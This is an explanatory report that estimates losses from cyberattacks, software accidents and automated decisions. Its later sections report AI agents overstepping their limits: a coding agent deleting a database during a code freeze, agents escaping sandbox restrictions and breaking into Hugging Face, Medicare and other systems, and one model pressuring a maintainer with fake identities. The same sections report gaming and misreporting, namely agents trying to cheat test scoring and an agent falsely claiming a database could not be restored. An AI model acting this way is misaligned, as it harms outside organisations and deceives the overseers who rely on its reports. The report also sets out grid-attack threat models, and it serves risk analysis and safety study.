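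In its 2024 results, UnitedHealth put the attack's cost for the year at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. This figure covers the company's response and lost business, but not the losses of the clinics and pharmacies that could not get paid. It therefore isn't comparable with the CMC's figure for JLR, which includes losses at businesses that depend on JLR.

UnitedHealth also advanced about $9 billion to health care providers while claims were stalled. This gives a sense of how much money the stoppage at one company delayed, but it is not a loss, because providers had to repay the advances and most of the payments they were waiting for eventually arrived. But a small practice that cannot pay its staff for a month may go out of business even if the insurer later pays every claim.

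This attack happened before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work, and investigators have not reported that AI contributed to it. So, as far as anyone knows, neither billion-dollar stoppage required AI.

### Ahold Delhaize

On October 11, 2026, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize noticed suspicious activity in its network and took systems offline as a precaution. The group owns Albert Heijn, the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, as well as Delhaize in Belgium and American chains such as Food Lion and Stop & Shop. Its shops stayed open, but some ran short of fruit, vegetables and dairy products. Albert Heijn took no online orders for 11 days.

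IamExpat's *Albert Heijn faces €150 million sales hit after cyberattack* reports two Dutch retail experts' estimates of the company's lost sales. Laurens Sloot, a professor at the University of Groningen, assumed that shops lost 20–25% of their normal €360 million in weekly sales in the first week, or up to €90 million. Online sales, normally €40 million a week, fell to zero, and he expected another €20 million in lost sales as deliveries restarted. He estimated a total loss of about €150 million. Erik Hemmes assumed that shop sales were only 10% lower for about a week and a half, and estimated a total of €120 million.

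Sloot based his figure partly on what he had heard about extra sales at other supermarkets. Those sales count toward Albert Heijn's loss but not the country's, because the shoppers still got their groceries.

The company later estimated that the whole group would lose €200–250 million in sales and €75–100 million in underlying operating profit in the fourth quarter, according to Perrin, Rhodes and Palmen (2026), in *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen*. Each euro of lost sales would thus cost it about 40 cents of profit, ten times the 4 cents or so that Ahold Delhaize earns on each euro of sales in an ordinary year. The loss is so much larger because the company avoided buying some goods but still had to pay for its shops and staff. The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250 million in lost sales* notes that the profit figure excludes the cost of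 responding to the attack, which the company expects to be marginal.

The lost profit averaged between €7 million and €9 million a day over the 11 days. At that rate, the stoppage would have cost the company $1 billion after three to four months. The share price rose by 2.4% on the day of the announcement because the previous quarter's results were better than investors had expected.

Ahold Delhaize confirmed on October 19 that someone had acted maliciously, but would not describe the attack or say whether anyone had demanded a ransom, according to Martin (2026), in *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands*. Dutch police do not expect to be able to share more until early next year, according to ANP's *Politie*.

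### The refrigeration attacks

In mid-October, other attacks warmed refrigerators in an estimated 350 to 700 French stores. A second wave on the night before November 2 hit six to twelve European countries, depending on the source. It affected some Ahold Delhaize stores in Belgium and Luxembourg. Attackers set freezers in Sweden and Estonia to 50°C, and some of the French units caught fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*.

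These stores had a *shared dependency*, which is a product, supplier or service whose failure hits many organisations at once. Many had refrigeration controllers from the Danish company Danfoss, and rival chains often buy from the same supplier. The controllers date from when technicians adjusted them in the store, but retailers later put them online to monitor temperatures remotely. According to Danfoss, the failures in France mainly involved old controllers for which it had stopped issuing patches.

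The known losses are small. A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat, and the Irish chain SuperValu removed chilled and frozen products from 13 stores, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*. Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* puts the total at millions of dollars. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. If attackers ruined €15,000 worth of food at every one of them, the loss would be

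13,000 × €15,000 = €195 million

A large supermarket could lose more than a butcher, and this sum leaves out fires and lost sales. But even an attack on every known vulnerable system would probably cost less than a billion dollars unless it kept stores closed for some time.

No one has claimed responsibility, and the attackers had not asked for money. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne thinks this points to sabotage. Others think the attackers wanted to show the public that someone can disrupt its food supply. Attackers with that aim would have less reason than thieves to care whether the attack pays for itself.

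### What is known about AI's part in these attacks

No published evidence links AI to the attack on Ahold Delhaize, and investigators have not said whether AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks. The head of France's cybersecurity agency, Vincent Strubel, blamed the October wave on "basic security shortcomings", such as weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet. Attackers can get past such passwords without AI. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that the attackers had not used a zero-day.

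Most claims about AI in these cases concern what it could do. Katrien Eggers, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre, said that attackers can now use AI to exploit weaknesses in any computer system. Claroty showed that this is true of such controllers by recreating a refrigeration attack for six dollars, but only after the first wave. HeadTopics' *AI-driven cyber threats surge as companies boost defenses* includes the refrigerators without any evidence that the attackers used AI. A Reuters columnist in The Jakarta Post was more careful, warning of economic costs if AI is "supercharging" such activity.

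The best reason to suspect AI is the number of stores affected, because someone had to find hundreds of exposed controllers and repeat the same work on each. AI agents can do that work with little human effort, but so can an ordinary script if many of the stores use the same controller.

The same uncertainty applies to cyberattacks in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but did not determine whether AI had made attacks larger or more severe overall, because cause and effect are hard to establish. The report also judged that AI could not carry out attacks autonomously, but the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns have since made that judgement out of date. Neither campaign caused a known stoppage on the scale of JLR's, so the effect of AI on severity is still uncertain.

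AI could help attackers stop large companies more often and reach more of a company's systems before anyone notices. It could also reduce how many days repairs take. Ahold Delhaize's finance chief, Jolanda Poots-Bijl, said that AI helps the company detect attacks and restore systems much faster than before, though she gave no figures. In the stoppage formula, AI cannot change how many cars a factory makes in a day or how many firms supply it.

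### The $100 billion blackout

Almost every organisation depends on electricity, so a power grid has more dependents than any company. In July 2026, van der Merwe examined one severe case in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, an AI-enabled attack on the American grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage. The report estimates that such a loss would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. (Lloyd's imagined a blackout of similar reach, affecting 93 million people, in a 2015 scenario described by Fortune (2015).) The implied cost per person is

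$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 a day

The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which was not caused by an attack, allows a rough check of GovAI's estimate. It cut off power to more than 50 million people, according to The MIT Press Reader's *When the Lights Went Out*. Dhillon's *Black Thursday* cites press estimates that it cost $6–10 billion, or about $120–200 per person. If the average person was without power for about a day, the daily cost per person was close to the one that estimate implies.

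American prices have risen by about 80% since 2003, so the same blackout might now cost $215–360 per person. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cost $100 billion in three to five days. The daily cost could also rise as a blackout continues, because factories can make up a lost day more easily than a lost week, and backup generators run out of fuel. GovAI's figure is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, but a blackout somewhat shorter than a week might be enough.

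GovAI calls this blackout four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The best-known attack took place in December 2015, when a Russian military unit cut off more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Allianz Commercial (2026) gives the duration as six hours. Multiplying people by hours gives

| | People | Hours | Person-hours |
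|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | 6 | 1.2 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 168 | 16.8 billion |

The scenario is 14,000 times as large. But Allianz Commercial counts hundreds of thousands of homes rather than people, and if there were 200,000 homes with two or three people in each, the ratio would be closer to 6,000.

The United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), but a senior energy official warned that the grid's expansion was giving attackers more targets. In Britain, an attack linked to Iran disabled a power-generation facility for four days, according to a Telegraph report cited by the security company TrendAI. Losing one facility does not necessarily leave customers without power, because other power stations can usually make up the difference.

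### Why the attack would be hard to organise

The GovAI report describes two general ways to cause such a long blackout. Attackers could physically damage important grid equipment, or set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep operators from restoring power. A cascade alone would not be enough, because operators would start restoring power immediately.

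The main limit on both routes appears to be attackers' ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route is held back by just one technical obstacle that an AI model could remove.

A simple calculation shows why the number of targets matters so much. Suppose that an attacker has to remain hidden in 100 networks until the day of the attack, and that discovery in any one of them would alert the rest. If the chance of discovery is 2% per network and the networks are independent, the chance of staying hidden everywhere is

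0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 13%

At 5% per network, it falls below 1%. Real defenders are less well connected than this. Several years ago, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said efforts to use one utility's discovery to protect the whole industry were in their infancy. It also pointed out that attackers in the Lloyd's scenario needed to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted. A grid attack could therefore succeed despite many failures, as long as they didn't alert defenders.

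### How far AI would help

AI agents already give attackers some of the capacity they lacked. Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations and Claude Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's industrial cyber range suggest that one team could now work on many more targets.

But Vapor Panda was spying rather than preparing to attack all its targets at once, and few of its break-ins are confirmed. Models have also improved less at hiding than at breaking in, and an attack on a hundred networks would depend most on staying hidden. So far, AI seems to have done much more to relieve attackers' shortage of labour than to help them avoid discovery.

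GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. AI that let less skilled attackers black out 100 million people would probably also create more serious risks in other domains, so a developer should already have strong reasons to restrict it. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, and AI would not remove that prospect.

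This conclusion seems right for peacetime. It is weaker for a state already at war with the United States, because that state might have less to lose from retaliation. The argument about less skilled attackers also assumes that developers put safeguards in place for the other dangers.

States might prefer a smaller attack anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a highly capable attacker wants to inflict billions of dollars in direct losses on the United States without making retaliation certain. About 1 million customers lose power in that scenario. If each customer account serves two or three people, a week without power would cost about $2.5 billion at GovAI's implied rate. In a companion scenario involving a smaller utility, tens of thousands of customers lose power.

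GovAI considers $10 billion attacks on the grid qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones and suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards. If an outage costs $143 per person per day, $10 billion in damage is equivalent to a week without power for 10 million people. Such an attack would still be hard, since it would be about 1,400 times as disruptive as the 2015 attack in Ukraine. A test for this threshold would have to measure whether a model helps a team attack many utilities at once without being noticed. AISI's published ranges do not measure this, because each simulates a single organisation and none has a security team watching for the intruder.

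## Accidents in software, operations and automated decisions

A software company can send a faulty update to its customers without breaking into their systems, because they have already agreed to install it. An attacker who wants to black out a large part of a country, by contrast, has to get into dozens of utilities without raising an alarm.

An accident here means a loss that nobody intended and no attacker caused. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems without being told to is harder to classify, because nobody intended the harm but there was still an intruder. The size of the loss depends on how much harm the error does in each system, how many systems it reaches, how fast it acts, and how long people take to reverse it.

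Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent set its prices, and the agent misplaces a decimal point, so the shop loses $50 on every sale. If the shop makes ten sales an hour and the owner notices after ten hours, she loses $5,000. If the same agent makes the same mistake at 1,000 shops, they lose $5 million in total. If bargain hunters also push each shop's sales up to 1,000 an hour, the total rises to $500 million. The owners can avoid most of this loss if they cancel the orders before the goods ship, but very little of it afterwards.

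### Two large accidents without modern AI

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows machines. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million per company. The total is about 123 times that average, so the average must cover only the companies that the outage hit. Average losses ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*.

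Parametrix published this estimate five days after the outage, before most companies could have added up their losses. It also sells insurance against such outages, so it benefits from a large figure. But the estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies and all indirect losses, so the worldwide total was probably higher. Parametrix expected insurers to cover no more than 10–20% of the $5.4 billion, because many companies had policies with large deductibles and low limits.

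Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated that it might owe its customers $380 million, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*. That sum is more than two and a half times Parametrix's average for an airline. CrowdStrike replied that Delta was using the outage as an excuse for its own failings. If CrowdStrike is right, much of Delta's loss came from its slow recovery (the fourth factor) rather than from the error.

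CrowdStrike reported about $60 million in delayed sales, around 1% of what Parametrix estimated its customers lost. Its market value fell by more than $20 billion at one point. That gives it a strong reason to be careful, but other companies bore most of the cost of the mistake.

The second accident affected only one company but unfolded much faster. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had left a function it no longer used in the program that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, Knight installed new code in this program incorrectly in late July 2012. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. While processing 212 customer orders, the program sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or nearly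 1,500 a second.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies that it did not own and now had to buy back, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these trades:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

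At this rate, the program would have lost about $51 million if it had been switched off after five minutes, and $1 billion if it had been left on for 98 minutes. These figures are rough because part of the loss arose later, as Knight got rid of the shares. Most of the $460 million went to the traders on the other side, so the net loss was far smaller.

Both accidents began with simple errors. CrowdStrike's was expensive because so many companies ran its software and technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Knight's was expensive because nobody stopped the program in time. Either a person or an AI system could make a similar mistake in either setting.

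### Zillow's home-buying losses

The property website Zillow relied on an automated model to price homes that it bought and resold through a business called Zillow Offers. The business helped Zillow earn a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021, and the company then bought homes much faster, according to Fortune (2022). By spring the housing market had overheated and the model was struggling to predict prices. Zillow's holdings rose from 3,142 homes in the second quarter to 9,790 in the third, according to GeekWire.

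In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut its workforce by 25%. Its homes division had made an adjusted loss of $380.1 million in the third quarter. That quarter's results included a write-down of about $304 million, because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. According to the company announcement, reproduced by ChartExchange, Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Presumably it had already agreed to buy them, so it could not stop the losses as soon as it found the mistake. The write-down and the expected further losses total $544–569 million.

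The write-down averaged about $31,000 per home across all 9,790 homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 of them for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On these figures, the model overestimated prices by only about 8% on average.

The model was clearly part of the reason Zillow closed its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that prices had been harder to forecast than the company expected, partly because of the pandemic. But the company also said that operating on a large enough scale to be consistently profitable would have taken too much capital, made earnings too volatile and brought too low a return, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. A few weeks earlier, Zillow had blamed a labour shortage for a pause in buying. That explanation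 was incomplete but partly true, because a backlog in preparing and reselling homes did delay sales.

People also decided how many homes to buy, based on the model's estimates. If Zillow had still held 3,142 homes, an average error of $31,000 would have cost it about $97 million. By that measure, roughly two thirds of the write-down came from the decision to expand. Staff may also have increased the error. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers as prices rose. This second-hand account on an investment site deserves limited weight, but if it is true, the company was overriding the lower offers its model would have produced.

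Zillow's case is therefore best described as a large business mistake in which an automated system played an important part. As with Knight, much of the money stayed in the economy, since it went to people who sold Zillow their homes for too much.

### Coding agents that deleted things

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a database of business executives' contact details. The investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes were allowed. The agent then wrongly told him he could not restore the database, according to Fortune (2025).

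Lemkin recovered the data by hand, although a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. Masad also announced a stricter separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The known financial loss was close to zero because the agent's error, though serious and quickly made, affected one customer and a backup existed. The false statement about the backup is arguably more worrying than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

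An outage at Amazon involved a much larger system, but AI's part in it is disputed. In mid-December 2025, a service for Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The interruption mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

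In a statement to CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*), Amazon called the event brief and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone gave the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent used that access to delete something important. Better access controls would have stopped either a person or an agent from doing this. But a human engineer with the same access might not have chosen to delete the whole environment, so the AI may have made a difference even if there was also "user error". Neither account is ideal, because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, which it sells.

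The dispute continued when Amazon's engineers met to discuss later incidents. According to press reports described by Fortune (2026), an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Nobody has published an estimate of what the Kiro interruption cost.

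None of these AI cases reached a billion dollars. Zillow's comes closest, at somewhat more than half a billion, and its managers' decisions contributed at least as much to the loss as the model did. Larger losses may have gone unreported, because companies rarely have to disclose what caused an outage and have good reasons not to blame a tool they sell. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that AI accidents have yet cost nearly as much as the CrowdStrike update. To cause that much damage, an error would have to get into something that thousands of organisations use.

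### AI-written code in software that everyone uses

Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before merging it. AI lets programmers write changes faster than colleagues can read them, so more errors could get into the program and cause accidents.

The best evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of the changes were labelled as AI-written.

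| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by only 1.5. If human review had been catching many serious errors, one would expect more *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change). However, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise when individual developers started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

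This is evidence against the claim that AI is filling software with faults, but a flat or falling error rate can still produce more errors when there is more code. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and the reverts among them by 1.4. The company was therefore undoing more changes than before, though a smaller share of the total.

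Revert rates are also a poor measure of the rare faults that cause very large losses. If one change in 100,000 caused a serious outage, a sample of 196,212 changes would contain about two such changes. If AI doubled that rate, the sample would contain about four, and the difference could easily be chance. A study would need many millions of changes to detect the doubling, and it would have to record outages instead of reverts.

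He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out some harm to it, because their measures miss many defects and outages. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The earlier research they review is mixed. One study of open-source projects found that the coding tool Cursor made code more complex over time, while a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other programmers to maintain.

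The company they studied sells software to other businesses, but a fault in open-source code can spread much further because thousands of products may include that code. Several studies have looked at how carefully people review AI-written changes to open-source projects.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people made together with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these changes came from people who did not own any of the code they were changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects for AI research, where AI had left traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. People typically reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The median gap in review rates between pull requests with and without traces was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after accounting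 for who was contributing. The review rate was much lower for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring. In the typical project, almost no changes were merged without review, whether a person or an agent had written them, and review of agents' changes was improving. Projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for agents' changes to tests (69%) than for their bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they judged the risk of each change. The study gives every project equal weight. This describes the typical project well but is a poor way to estimate the risk from shared dependencies, because one unreviewed change in a widely used program can matter more than thousands in programs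 that few people use.

None of these studies measures how often AI-written code causes outages. Together, they suggest that people are reading a smaller share of the code in some places, but nobody has yet found a matching rise in faults.

Software makers can limit the damage from faults they miss by sending an update to a few machines first, which works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' machines and noticed the crashes before going further, the largest American companies would have lost about $54 million instead of $5.4 billion, assuming losses rise in proportion to the number of machines.

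Testing updates before installing them widely conflicts with the need to install security patches quickly, and will do so more often as software makers release more patches. A short trial on a small share of machines seems the best compromise for most patches, since waiting a few hours adds little to an exposure that usually lasts weeks.

### Financial systems that err together

A shared AI model can do the same harm as a shared program even if it never crashes, because banks and funds that rely on it may all make the same bad decision at once.

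Lending is the simplest example. Suppose a lender's model underestimates the share of borrowers who will default by one percentage point, and the lender loses 60% of the value of each loan that defaults. The extra loss on $5 billion of loans is

$5 billion × 1% × 60% = $30 million

This error would cause a loss of $1 billion if it affected about $167 billion of loans, the combined lending of about 33 such lenders. All of them will make the mistake if they buy the same model, but only some will if each has its own. The mistake would also be slow to reverse, because lenders may not discover it for a year or more and cannot simply take back the loans.

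In trading, the danger is how quickly models can act. Suppose that 50 funds each hold $2 billion of the same bonds, and each would sell a tenth of them in a crisis. If the funds used different models, they would sell at different times, and some might buy because the price was low. If they all used the same model, they could try to sell $10 billion of bonds within minutes, when hardly anyone is buying. The price would fall sharply, which could make other models sell too. During Knight's accident, other firms were behaving normally, so Knight could still trade with them.

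*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, thinks AI agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee thinks this could happen even when each agent works as intended. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, has also warned that trading agents could collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

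The cost of such an event would be hard to measure, because a fall in bond prices is partly a transfer from those who sell at low prices to those who buy, and prices may recover within days. The lasting losses would come from firms that fail before then, or from banks that cut lending to healthy businesses. But financial markets are so large that a billion-dollar loss could happen without a major crisis.

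The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial regulators in different countries. In 2024 it warned that shared AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together more closely and worsen a shortage of cash in the markets, according to Investment Executive. In an August 2026 letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, named the most advanced AI among the most pressing new risks to the financial system, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026).

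For now, most financial firms give agents little autonomy. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still made. 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee considers agents' role in the most important financial functions limited. These percentages don't account for the size of firms, though, and a few large firms with autonomous agents could move a market on their own.

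Banks may also come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) finds that advances in AI are tying the financial system more closely together through common technologies and providers, and that operational risks have become a more prominent threat to stability. If many banks used one supplier's model to approve payments, an outage there could stop payments at all of them. Such a failure would resemble the CrowdStrike outage more than a market crash, and the evidence for this risk is stronger because companies have already suffered similar losses from ordinary software.

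Regulators have responded mainly with guidance. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, starting with the responsibilities of their boards and senior managers. Such guidance should reduce mistakes inside each firm, but it does much less about the risk that arises when many firms use the same model, even if each follows good practice. Regulators also can't count on people to step in. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*.

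There is still little evidence on whether AI systems would err together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened. The Bank said it was running simulations of herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. One of these, Project Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. Such experiments could show whether agents built on the same model tend to sell together, but not how many real firms use the same model for the same decisions. Regulators would need data from the firms to find that out, and few collect it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes an early 2025 survey of the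 board's members, which drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of them gathered data on the use of AI, but only a few gathered any on whether AI was making markets move together.

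## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems unasked

In 2026 several AI developers had accidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, these organisations had not agreed to run the software that harmed them. Such an intrusion needs the same investigation and clean-up as an attack by criminals. None of the disclosures includes a figure for the losses, so any estimate has to start from what the agents reached and what work stopped.

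### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack software to retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach.

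In those two days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. They had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

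Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

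The agents had read a public description of the scoring program, which also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20.

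### Anthropic's and Google's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag challenge with a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests.

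| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Login details and several hundred rows of live data at a company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised this in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published, and further systems at a security company | Considered it, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
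| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but a developer running that many tests should expect several such incidents. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Anthropic's earliest case came a month before, although the article calls Gemini's the first known case of its kind. The article does not give a cost or describe what Gemini reached.

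### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign the agent had seen patient records.

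*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Australian government failed to detect the breach and did not hear of it from OpenAI until September 10. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The government still set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a newer platform, so even a minor intrusion cost it some money.

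### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which one of seven models tried to solve one of two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

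In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from any of the cases, but thought that in several of them only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

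Mythos 5 entered other organisations' systems unasked in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this in general. Most of the actions came from one long sequence by one agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet, according to OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also strayed in runs where they had everything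 they needed.

AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

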